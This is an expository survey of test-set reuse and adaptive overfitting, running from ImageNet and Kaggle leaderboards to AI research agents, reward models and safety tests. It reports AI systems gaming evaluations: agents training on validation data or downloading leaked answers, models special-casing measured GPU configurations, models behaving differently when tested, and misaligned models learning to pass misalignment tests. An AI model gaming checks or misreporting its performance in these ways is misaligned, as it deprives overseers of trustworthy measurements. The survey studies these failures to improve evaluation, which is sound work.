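They also showed how easily a test set can become harder. From one pool of correctly labelled ImageNet candidates, they assembled three test sets that differed in how often workers had picked each photograph as showing its object. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the most frequently picked photographs, 3.2 points lower on photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 11.8 points lower on photographs matched to the originals' pick rates. The table uses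 the matched set. Pick rates don't fully explain its difficulty, because workers picked the matched photographs slightly more often than the originals, yet models were much less accurate on them.

A simple model shows how harder photographs can lower every score and leave the ranking intact. Give each photograph a difficulty τ, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and give each classifier a skill s. Let the classifier be right with probability Φ(s − τ). Its population accuracy is then

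Φ( (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1) )

which rises with skill on any test set. If the new photographs lower the quantity inside Φ by 0.4, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 81%, and one with 80% falls to 67%. The better classifier loses less, as in the real data. Recht and colleagues offer this model as an illustration and do not claim that it is the true explanation.

The evidence from new photographs doesn't rule out that reuse may have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. In that case, all the scores would drop on new photographs, but later models' scores would drop no more than earlier ones'. Ruling this out requires a second test set from exactly the same population, which most Kaggle competitions have.

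### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle randomly divides each competition's test set into a public and a private part. Participants see only their public scores until the competition ends, when the private scores decide the winner. The private part therefore serves as fresh data.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. With heavy overfitting, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled. In 33 of the 34, a line fitted to all the submissions lay close to the diagonal where the two scores are equal. The exception was a competition on recognising surfaces with a robot. Its organisers confirmed that the public and private test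 data came from different distributions.

Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues repeated the comparison for the top 10% in each competition. Among the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, public and private scores differed little in two and by about one point in the other two. Of those last two, only the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge had public scores that were too high. It had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public examples. With that many submissions and examples, the majority-vote attack on coin-flip labels would overstate accuracy by about 20 points.

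A more sensitive test did find signs of overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how likely a random split of the test set would be to produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. In most of the four competitions, improbably large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as would be expected if teams had adapted to the public scores. However, with test sets this large, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The calculation also treats submissions as unrelated, although many teams use the same software. Some adaptation probably occurred, but its effect was typically below one point.

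The few large gaps between public and private scores mostly had causes other than reuse. One competition used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, split by person, and another had 90 public examples. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that mismatched test sets may be a more pressing problem than reuse. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots the competitions with the largest average differences between public and private scores, but either adaptation or a poor split could have produced those differences.

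*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a clearer case of overfitting, in a competition on Higgs boson data with nearly 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. Its public results also showed a sharp peak that was absent from its private results, which is stronger evidence of overfitting than the fall in rank, since ranks can change through noise when many scores are close.

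### Why ordinary researchers overfit so little

The majority-vote attack begins with classifiers whose errors are unrelated, but real models make many of the same errors. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs, counting two models as agreeing on a photograph if both were right or both were wrong. The average pair agreed on 85% of photographs, and would have agreed on 62% if their errors had been independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the photographs, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

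Models that agree this often also have similar sampling errors. When two equally accurate models are scored on 50,000 photographs, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points if they agree on 85% of them and 0.28 points if they agree on 62%. If the first model's score is accurate, a similar model's score is unlikely to be far off, so the ordinary union bound counts much the same failure twice. Under Mania and colleagues' refined bound, ImageNet's validation set can be used to evaluate about four times as many models fixed in advance. If some photographs are easy for every model and errors on the rest are independent, the number rises to about 100 million.

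These figures are only a partial explanation because they apply to models fixed in advance. Quadrupling the number of models adds just 1.4 to its logarithm, but the tree of models that an adaptive researcher might have tried can be astronomically large. Mania and colleagues prove a stronger result for adaptive researchers if a small set of classifiers can stand in for the whole tree. With enough similarity, exact scores could support about as many queries as the Gaussian mechanism does. This condition is hard to check because the tree includes models that nobody built. The available evidence comes from models that an automatic search for network designs did try on CIFAR-10. Twenty of them, picked at random, agreed on 97.5% of photographs on average, which raised the permitted number of models about tenfold.

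A large number of classes may also help. Mania and colleagues cite evidence for this from Vitaly Feldman, Roy Frostig and Moritz Hardt, and the coin-flip example suggests a reason. An analyst who learns that one label is wrong knows the right one if there are only two labels, but still has nine possibilities if there are ten. Suppose an analyst submits 1,000 random classifiers on 10,000 photographs with equally likely labels, then takes a vote in which low scorers count against the labels they chose. The vote's score overstates its accuracy by ten percentage points with two labels, by about five with ten labels and by less than one with 100. ImageNet has 1,000 classes. But the number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because the Kaggle competitions that held up include one with only two classes, dogs and cats.

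In another proposal, Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt derived better guarantees for analysts who cannot make arbitrary use of answers from the distant past. The final step of the majority-vote attack uses all 1,000 earlier answers at once. If each query could depend only on the ten most recent yes-or-no answers, it would have at most 1,024 versions. A union bound over all the versions of 1,000 queries then gives a margin of 3.0 points on 10,000 photographs, instead of 18.7 for an analyst who remembers everything. Researchers forget old scores, but a model they have improved for months still reflects those scores, so limited human memory alone does not satisfy the assumption.

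Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may imitate the Ladder without intending to. If they change their approach only when a model clearly beats the previous best, the other scores don't influence what they do next. Bertran and colleagues propose instead that successful strategies have short descriptions. Recht and colleagues considered two explanations, the Ladder and the limited variety of models that standard training produces, and found little evidence for preferring one to the other. Several of these mechanisms may operate together.

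The Ladder explanation is weaker when developers can run many private tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, criticises this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes. Some developers could test several variants before release and publish only the best result. Selection alone inflates the published score. The best of 20 equally good variants with unrelated errors will score about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. A reader could correct for this if the developer disclosed all 20 tests. The developer also sees the 19 unpublished scores and can use them to design the next variant, so its choices may depend on far more than the public records.

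### Several criteria, many records

A benchmark with many kinds of record may give developers a great deal of information, even if they respond only to clear records. Language-model benchmarks often report separate scores for different tasks, and users disagree about which tasks matter. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies this with a weighted leaderboard.

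Each model f has a profile of d population losses, one per criterion, where each loss lies between 0 and 1 and lower is better. A weighting w assigns the criteria non-negative weights that add up to 1. In each round, an analyst submits a model and requests a weighting, and both choices may depend on all earlier replies. The mechanism must estimate the best weighted loss among the models submitted so far:

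V(w) = min over submitted models f of ( w₁R₁(f) + … + w_dR_d(f) )

where Rⱼ(f) is the model's loss on criterion j. The mechanism succeeds if every reply is within α of the correct value. If only one weighting is allowed, the task is the one that the Ladder performs.

Allouah and Duchi use a benchmark's frontier capacity to measure how many records it permits. Frontier capacity is the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which, for each new profile, a single permitted weighting puts it ahead of all the earlier ones by at least a margin γ.

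They give an example with two criteria and three models, whose loss profiles are (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). On a leaderboard with equal weights, their losses are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the second model sets a record by 0.1 and the third sets none. But with all the weight on the second criterion, the third model's loss is 0.1, while the best earlier loss is 0.4. All three models therefore count towards the frontier capacity at a margin of 0.1.

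With one fixed weighting of the criteria, as in the Ladder, a margin of 0.1 permits at most 11 profiles. If users can ask only about single criteria, the limit is at most 1 + d/γ profiles, where d is the number of criteria and γ is the margin. For ten criteria at the same margin, that is 101. If users can ask about any mixture of criteria, the number of profiles can grow exponentially with d, even at a fixed margin.

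### From log k to √k

A high frontier capacity lets an analyst use the leaderboard to answer ordinary adaptive queries. Take a sequence of profiles, each of which sets a record by γ under its own weighting. Suppose the analyst wants to know the population average of some function g with values between −1 and 1. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Take the next profile in the sequence and build a model with almost that profile, shifting all its losses slightly up or down according to the average of g.
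2. Submit the model and request the weighting under which the profile sets a record. The shift is too small to cancel the margin, so the new model is still the best.
3. Subtract the known part of the reported loss and rescale the rest, which gives the average of g with an error of at most 4α/γ.

The analyst can use this answer to choose the next function, then repeat the procedure with the next profile. The leaderboard reports only the best loss, but it answers an adaptive query in every round. The number of such queries it can answer is the smaller of k and the number of profiles in the sequence. The lower bound for general adaptive queries therefore applies, and the sample size must be at least of order √k once the capacity reaches k.

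For any fixed number of criteria d, the required sample grows only as log k, although the constant may grow exponentially with d. Because the capacity can grow exponentially with d, the required sample grows as √k once d is at least a constant times log k. For a million submissions, ln k is about 14 and √k is 1,000. These results hold at a fixed accuracy and do not give usable constants.

A simulation by Allouah and Duchi, with 2,000 coin-flip-labeled examples and up to 4,096 submissions, gives an idea of how many criteria this takes. With 36 criteria, their construction could make each of the 4,095 random predictors set a record under some weighting and so reveal that predictor's sampling error. At the 90th percentile of 1,000 runs, the largest error on the leaderboard was more than four times as large as with a single fixed weighting.

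The required sample still grows as √k if the leaderboard withholds the scores and reports only an approximately best model. The analyst can submit two models with nearly the same profile, one shifted by the unknown average of g and the other by a known amount. The winner shows which shift is lower, so the analyst can narrow down the average by binary search over the known amount. Each comparison uses up a fresh profile, but reaching a fixed accuracy takes only a constant number of comparisons, which does not change the growth rate.

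Limiting users to comparing models on one criterion at a time helps, because √k then becomes necessary only when the number of criteria is of order k. But users who care about a mixture of tasks can no longer find the best model for their purpose.

### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi's mechanism, the Frontier Ladder, extends the Ladder to many weightings. It keeps a list of profiles, which starts with the worst possible one, and handles each submission as follows:

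1. Compute the model's losses on the holdout set.
2. Find the weighting under which the model improves most on the listed profiles, and compare this improvement with a threshold, using the same noisy test as Thresholdout.
3. If the improvement is too small, leave the list unchanged. Otherwise, add Gaussian noise to the model's losses and put the noisy profile on the list.
4. Reply with the best listed loss under the weighting that the user requested.

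The second step has to consider every permitted weighting, not just the requested one. Suppose the list contains a model with profile (0, 1), and a model with profile (1, 0) arrives while the user asks only about the first criterion. The new model looks useless, but it would be the best choice for a later user who cares only about the second criterion. When all mixtures are allowed, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the most favourable weighting efficiently.

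Differential privacy limits what the list reveals. If the frontier capacity limits the list to L additions, the required sample size is of order √L/α², ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of criteria. The mechanism can also publish the whole list, so users can compute the best loss for any weighting themselves.

The guarantee may be of little use at realistic sizes. For two criteria and an accuracy of ten points, the paper's general formula allows for as many as 160,000 additions, so with 1,000 submissions it is no better than a mechanism that allows for a new record every time. The true capacity may be lower than 160,000. Allouah and Duchi ask whether simpler mechanisms could protect useful comparisons at realistic sample sizes. When the capacity is very large, they instead add noise to the best loss in every round, which requires a sample of order √k.

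### An attack with routers

Allouah and Duchi tested whether the problem can arise on real benchmarks by attacking archived results from four sets of language-model tests. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite, come from a project for standardised evaluation. The other two are LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers models with freely available parameters. The archives record how each model did on each question, so they did not have to run any models.

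The attacker first uses a separate set of calibration questions to choose two good models that tend to fail on different questions. On HELM Capabilities, these are xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3. The attacker then creates thousands of routers, which are rules that randomly assign each question to one of the two models. The attacker submits the routers, sees which ones the leaderboard singles out, and builds one last router that sends each question wherever most of the selected routers send it. As in the majority-vote attack, only the last submission depends on earlier feedback.

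Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of leaderboard. Under scalar feedback, the leaderboard reveals a router's average loss only if the router sets a new record. Under Pareto feedback, it reveals a router's loss on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all the tasks and better on at least one. The attacker keeps the revealed routers whose average loss is below the midpoint between the two chosen models' losses.

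In each of 250 trials, the researchers randomly split the remaining questions into a reused set, which supplied the leaderboard's feedback, and a held-out set, which they used only at the end. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. The score gap in the table is the 90th percentile, across trials, of the largest difference during a trial between the best published loss and the best loss on the held-out questions. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the original models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

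| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |
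| Average | | | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions. It chooses between two models, and on those questions its choices are unrelated to which model answers correctly. Its expected loss is therefore midway between theirs, so the better model outperforms it.

The number of routers revealed explains much of the difference between the two leaderboards. On HELM Lite, Pareto feedback revealed about 13,000 random routers per trial, because a router that is unremarkable on average often has an unusual combination of results across ten tasks. Scalar feedback revealed only two routers in all 250 trials, so the scalar gap of 2.0 points on that benchmark must be mostly ordinary sampling error. LiveBench was vulnerable even to scalar feedback. Only about two routers were revealed per trial, but the reused set had just 204 questions,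 so a router could gain a lot by luck.

Requiring a clear margin for each record reduced the rate of false winners but did not eliminate them. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin lowered the false-winner rate to 66.8% under Pareto feedback and 8.4% under scalar feedback. Larger margins lowered the rates further, but on three of the four benchmarks, very large margins also made the published results under Pareto feedback less accurate because they withheld real improvements.

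Allouah and Duchi stress that these constructed attacks do not show how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. Few developers submit tens of thousands of random routers, and those who use common methods may never come near the frontier capacity that the theory allows. But the ImageNet replication tested progress on a single score, so its reassuring result may not hold for developers who choose their next step from many task-level comparisons. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and check the resulting gains on fresh questions.

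## AI research agents that search against a validation set

It is hard to trace which scores influenced a human researcher's later models, because people remember more than they write down. Experimenters can control what an AI agent carries over from an earlier run, since a fresh copy's only information about that run is what its prompt contains. Bertran, Roth and Wu used this to test how much a successful model depends on the data that an agent repeatedly scored it on.

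Their experiments follow the game between analyst and mechanism almost exactly. The analyst is an agent they call the explorer, and the validation set takes the place of the holdout set. A program outside the agent's workspace computes the scores. The experimenters also set aside examples that they use only afterwards, to check for overfitting.

Bertran and colleagues ran the explorer on eight data sets. Five were for classification: census records, synthetic gene-expression data, the sentiment of short texts, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On the other three, the explorer trained an image generator, a language model and a reward model. It received exact scores for up to several hundred iterations, yet its validation scores stayed close to its scores on the untouched examples. The two could have diverged, since the majority-vote attack would overstate accuracy by 7.7 points after 300 queries on 5,000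 coin-flip labels, as many labels as the CIFAR-10 validation set has.

### Passing a strategy through 32 tokens

To test their proposal that successful strategies have short descriptions, Bertran and colleagues used two further agents:

1. Each time the explorer sets a new validation record, the experimenters save a checkpoint. The compressor reads the explorer's logs and code and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
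2. The reproducer, a fresh agent, receives only this description and the training data. It writes its own training script and may not search for better settings.
3. The experimenters score the reproducer's model on the validation set and compare it with the explorer's.

One CIFAR-10 description specifies the network type, layer width, learning rate, batch size and several other settings in 63 tokens.

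With 32-token descriptions, the reproducer scored at most 5% worse than the explorer, in relative terms, on 38 of 41 checkpoints. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. The count was the same with 64 tokens. The descriptions carried information, because reproducers given a blank one performed only about as well as the explorer's first model. In one language-modelling run, 16 tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply at 8 tokens, which left no room for the batch size and other settings.

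With a 5% tolerance, the reproducer can fall 4.7 points short of an accuracy of 94%, so a checkpoint could pass even if a few points of the explorer's score came from overfitting. The experiment therefore shows that most of the performance survives compression, but it cannot confirm that small gains are real.

The description-length theorem also gives a weak guarantee for the reproducer's model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, the margin for a 32-token description is about 20 points. Real descriptions are far less varied than arbitrary strings of tokens, so a bound that gave more weight to likely descriptions would be tighter. Bertran and colleagues leave open how to construct one. Even a tight bound would cover only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

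### One bit for each query

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. Unlike the original Ladder, this version gave no scores and counted any improvement, however small. They also limited the information by stopping each run after 50 queries or seven improvements, whichever came first.

The guarantee again comes from counting. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. At the jth improvement, the explorer's history is determined by where the other j − 1 improvements fell among the remaining 49 queries. The number of possible histories Nⱼ is therefore at most the number of ways to choose j − 1 items from 49. Given the training data and the explorer's random choices, each history leads to one model. A union bound over the histories, with the 5% failure probability shared equally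 among the seven improvements, gives the margin

√( ln(280·Nⱼ) / (2n) )

where 280 is 2 × 7/0.05. For 5,000 validation examples, the margins are:

| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 points |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

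If the explorer saw exact accuracies instead, the fiftieth model could be any of 5,001⁴⁹ models, and the same kind of count would give a margin of about 20.5 points.

Because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative for accurate classifiers, Bertran and colleagues replace it with a bound that uses the measured accuracy. This multiplies the margin by about √(4p(1 − p)) at accuracy p, which roughly halves it at 94%. On the five classification tasks, the 95% confidence intervals extend between about 0.6 and 2.5 points from the validation score. Validation accuracy differed from accuracy on the untouched examples by 0.0 to 1.9 points, always within the intervals. If the intervals of two checkpoints do not overlap, the later model is better on the population.

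The one-bit explorer matched or slightly outperformed the explorer with exact scores on all eight data sets. Bertran and colleagues infer that the agent mostly chooses between strategies that differ enough for a yes-or-no answer to tell them apart. The result is weaker evidence about the last stage of tuning, where gains may be a few tenths of a point and many apparent improvements may be luck.

Unlike the reproduction test, the one-bit bound covers the explorer's own models. It is a theorem, but it holds only if the experimenters fix both limits in advance and keep the exact scores from the explorer. The claim that successful strategies usually have short descriptions is based on observations of one family of agents on eight data sets.

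### Agents that train on the validation set

If a high validation score comes from details of the validation set, a reproducer without that set should fail to match the score. Bertran and colleagues tested this prediction by trying to make agents overfit. They let the explorer open the validation examples and told it to maximise validation performance by any means. On five data sets they also used smaller validation sets, with only 200 images for CIFAR-10, and deliberately mislabelled some examples in two of them.

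The agents responded by training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Reproducers with 128-token descriptions fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38 of these checkpoints. They also fell that far short at 6 of the other 64, so the test correctly cleared the remaining 58, or 91% of the 64.

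This case was easy to detect, since anyone reading the training scripts could have seen what the agents were doing. It also breaks the rule that the analyst sees the sample only through the mechanism's answers. An agent that can alter the scoring program could inflate its score without the validation examples. The experiment does not test whether failed reproduction can detect gradual overfitting that occurs through scores alone, and a reproduction check with a 5% threshold would miss an overstatement of two or three points.

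### Validation scores in machine-learning competitions

Many research agents also decide how to evaluate themselves. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent typically sets aside some of the training data for validation, writes its own scoring code and submits the model with the best validation score. Edan Toledo and colleagues reported in 2025 that selecting each final submission by its score on the hidden test set instead would raise the share of runs that win a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. They also found that longer runs could end with worse submissions, apparently because of overfitting.

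However, selecting by test score exaggerates the overfitting. Among equally good submissions, it picks the one that scored highest on the test set by chance, so a gap would appear even if the agent had fixed all its submissions in advance.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *AIRA2* by running a research agent of the same name on 30 of the competitions. They split the labelled data once and gave the agent 80% for training. A separate program scored every candidate on another 10%, the search set, and showed the agent only the score. After the search ended, the program used the last 10%, the selection set, to choose the final submission.

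Researchers often report MLE-bench performance as a percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human competitors the agent beats. When AIRA2 scored itself, its average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. Under the new protocol, it was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute 13.0 and 18.4 points of the gain to the protocol, slightly less than the differences between these averages. Selecting by test score would have added only about four more points.

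They attribute the earlier decline to noise and faulty self-reported scores, and find little sign of overfitting to the validation data. Their main evidence is that choosing the final submission by its search-set score gave almost the same test results as choosing it by its score on the selection set, which the search had not used. Test results also kept improving as the search went on.

A fixed split makes it easier to compare similar models because their scores tend to rise or fall together with the luck of the sample. Suppose two models are both 87% accurate. If the agent scores each on a different set of 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If it scores both on the same set, and the models are both right or both wrong on 95% of the examples, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. An agent that draws a new split for each model will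 therefore more often mistake a lucky split for a better model.

Errors in the scoring code can do more damage. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a bug that produced a perfect validation score and ruined the rest of the search, since no later candidate could beat that score. In the case study *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), two agents ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. The evaluation loaded the wrong data split, so 8,730 of the experiments were scored on contaminated data before someone found the mistake.

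The AIRA2 experiment leaves two questions open. The protocol fixed the split, hid the labels and moved the scoring out of the agent's control together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 13 points came from noise and how much from faulty reporting. The comparison between the search set and the selection set also tests only the final choice. The search set guided the search that produced every candidate, and choosing with a fresh selection set cannot remove overfitting that all the candidates share. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that overfitting may become a problem as agents receive more computing power.

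### Later measurements

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, measured the gap between validation and test gains on 18 machine-learning research tasks outside Kaggle. Six agents, all using GPT-5.4, made 100 attempts per run, and the benchmark's software kept the test data from them. On a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst to the best possible result, the agents' average test gains ranged from 0.13 to 0.19. The average gap ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, or 13% to 30% of each agent's test gain. This measure ignores the direction of the gap, so it includes ordinary sampling error and cases where the test gain was larger.

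Results from October 2026 suggest even more clearly that adaptivity is not the main cause of the gap on MLE-bench. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) gave an agent 24 hours either to make a series of separate attempts that shared no information or to work in a single long session, where it could build on all its earlier results. Selecting by test score instead of the agent's own validation score would have gained 6.8 percentile points for the separate attempts, but only 1.9 for the long session.

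If adaptive overfitting were the main cause, the long session should have had the larger gap. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that its gap was smaller because the agent reused the same validation code, which made its scores comparable. Another possible reason is that separate attempts produce more varied submissions, so selecting among them by test score can improve the result more.

Running several agents at once widened the gap. On a smaller set of 14 competitions, the gap was 2.8 points for a single session, 4.0 for three parallel sessions, and 9.7 when the three agents could also message each other. The last figure could include some adaptive overfitting, since the agents could share results, but the experiment does not separate this from inconsistent scoring.

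### What the agents already know

Both of Bertran and colleagues' bounds assume that the agents have no information about the validation examples beyond what they get from the experiment. This assumption is doubtful for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose validation sets are halves of the standard evaluation sets. The language model was probably trained on papers that report which methods score well on those sets, and it may have memorised some of the examples. Neither the 32-token limit nor the one-bit feedback restricts this prior information.

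Bertran and colleagues reply that the explorer improved over many iterations instead of starting with its best model, and that the reproducer failed when its description was too short. They also made agents train their ImageNet models from scratch. These points count against wholesale memorisation, but a model could still benefit a little from published results. The gene-expression data are better evidence because they are synthetic, and the reproducer matched all four checkpoints on them. Bertran and colleagues recommend repeating the tests on data collected after the language model's training ended.

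Agents with internet access can also look up the answers. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of the 20 research tasks in AIRS-Bench. Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the agent's code and found that 5 of those 11 successes relied on leaked data or other unfair advantages. In one task, which involved answering questions about financial reports, the agent got a perfect score by downloading the correct answers from a public repository and building a lookup table.

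## Treating a trained policy as the analyst

The research agents were separate from the models they submitted for scoring. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself receives the scores, so it is both part of the analyst and the subject of each query. The table shows what each part of the game corresponds to for a leaderboard, a policy trained on a reward model, and a safety test that developers use to accept or reject finished models.

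| Part in the game | Leaderboard | Policy trained on a reward model | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Hidden test examples | Training prompts | The test's scenarios |
| Query | How often is this classifier right? | What average reward does this version earn? | How often does this model misbehave? |
| Answer | A score | Rewards for individual outputs | A pass or fail, or a score |
| Mechanism | The organiser's scoring program | The software that applies the reward model | The evaluation team |
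| Analyst | The participants | The optimisation procedure and the current policy | The developers who decide what to train next |

The middle column needs some justification. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a common simplification in which prompts come independently from a fixed distribution and the policy gives each prompt x an output y. If the reward r(x, y) is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the function

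q(x) = average of r(x, y) over the policy's outputs y for prompt x

defines a statistical query, and its population average is the policy's expected reward. Each update to the policy produces a new, adaptive query.

One could instead treat the human comparisons behind the reward model as the sample. Fitting the reward model then means asking for the parameters with the lowest average loss. Bassily and colleagues call such a request an optimisation query and extend their guarantees to cover it. Everything the policy later does with the reward model is post-processing. But such a guarantee concerns preferences between outputs like those in the comparisons, and training leads the policy to produce different ones. Liu and colleagues compare this shift to the feedback loops in adaptive data analysis. Taking prompts as the sample avoids the shift, because the prompts can stay the same while the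 policy changes. The reward model's mistakes on new outputs then count as evaluator bias.

### A guarantee against any optimiser

The best reason to apply the theory to trained policies is that Dwork and colleagues restrict the analyst only by denying it direct access to the sample. A policy far more capable than its developers could use each answer better, but it could not exceed a limit that depends only on what the answers reveal about the sample.

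*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) applies this reasoning to a search in which language models write programs for graphics processors. In each round, a model proposes a program, and the search keeps it only if it runs faster than the current best on a set of measured configurations. If the only feedback is whether each proposal was kept, the model receives k bits over k rounds. The sampling error on N measured instances is then at most of order √(k/N), whatever model makes the proposals.

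Without being told to, the models wrote some programs that gamed the measurements. In one task, the parameter d was 2 in every measured configuration. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a special fast path for d = 2, which made the program 8.1 times as fast as the original on those configurations but 10% slower on a held-out configuration with d = 3. Of 53 programs with a speed-up of at least 5% on the measured configurations, 16 failed to carry it over to the held-out configuration. Gallego attributes two of the 16 failures to hardware limits that left no room for improvement.

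These failures do not test the √(k/N) bound. The models received detailed timings for each configuration, which reveal far more than one bit per round. Some tasks had only about three measured configurations, and with ten rounds the margin from counting bits would exceed the full range of the score. Most importantly, the held-out configurations were deliberately chosen to differ from the measured ones, while the theorem is about fresh draws from the same population.

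### Four assumptions

The theory's guarantees are useful for judging an AI system only under four assumptions, and a leaderboard comes closest to meeting them all.

| Assumption | Leaderboard | Policy trained on a reward model | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population is fixed | Usually holds | Holds during training if the source of prompts does not change | Doubtful once people start using the model |
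| The population score is the thing wanted | Mostly holds if the labels are right | Fails, because the reward model only predicts preferences | Fails to the extent that unsafe models can pass |
| Information flows only through the mechanism | Holds if the labels stay secret | Fails, because the policy trains on the prompts themselves | Holds if developers see only the results |
| The system behaves alike in test and use | Holds for an ordinary classifier | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

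Deployment itself can change the population, for example when users learn what a new model can do and start asking it different questions.

The second assumption fails if, for example, a reward model overrates long answers to every prompt. Scoring more prompts will not reveal the error. Developers may repair the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a policy then adapts to the repaired version, and calls this cycle evaluator–policy co-adaptation. Each repair changes what the queries measure, while the policy keeps whatever it learned from the old evaluator.

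Reinforcement learning also gives the policy more information than the game allows. The policy gets the prompts and a separate reward for each output, and some training methods also use the evaluator's gradients. In a safety test, how much information leaks depends largely on whether developers read the scenarios that a model failed. Even a small leak can matter. Three of Gallego's task descriptions disclosed the held-out configuration by mistake, and some of the winning programs contained code specific to it. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated the search, that code no longer appeared.

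The fourth assumption is easy to overlook with classifiers, since a classifier gives the same photograph the same label wherever it runs. But a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Its score could then accurately estimate its behaviour in tests but be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

### Selecting with a test and training against it

A developer can use a misalignment test to choose among finished models or can include it in the training objective. Matt MacDermott argues that these uses are very different, with an example that the essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells. Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce aligned models. The test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned models. However, any misaligned model that fails could pass after a small change to its parameters.

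In the selection strategy, the developer trains a model on a random idea, discards it if it fails, and repeats until a model passes. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and the developer trains between five and six models on average to get one that passes.

In the training strategy, the developer adds a penalty for failing the test. If training makes the small change in every misaligned model that would have failed, all the misaligned models pass. Passing is then no evidence of alignment, and the chance of alignment may still be 10%. Unlike the 50%, this figure requires an assumption beyond Bayes' rule, that the penalty teaches misaligned models to pass and never makes one aligned.

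The theory of adaptive data analysis makes a similar distinction. Redrawing from a fixed list resembles scoring 1,000 classifiers that nobody adjusted to the holdout set, while training against the test resembles adjusting one classifier after every score. But the errors differ in kind, because the blind spots in MacDermott's test would remain even with unlimited scenarios and are therefore evaluator bias.

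Some common methods fall between selection and training. In rejection sampling, developers keep the outputs that a reward model rates highly and fine-tune the policy on them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that rejection sampling reduced emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to misbehave that can follow from narrow training, in 15 of 20 runs, though by only half a percentage point on average. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, fell in only 10% of runs. Because fine-tuning changes the model, Bayes' rule for choosing among finished models does not apply.

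### Weaker tests and related ideas

The 50% depends on a good test and a reasonable share of aligned models among those tested. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A researcher writing on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model a year later. Combining tests could help if their errors are independent. Requiring a model to pass two such 90% tests would raise the original 50% to 90%, but two tests with the same blind spots would be no better than one.

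Another objection is that training ideas are not independent draws. They come from the same research community and often involve similar methods, so they may work or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes will eventually get a pass either way, so the final model is aligned with probability 10%, the same as without a test.

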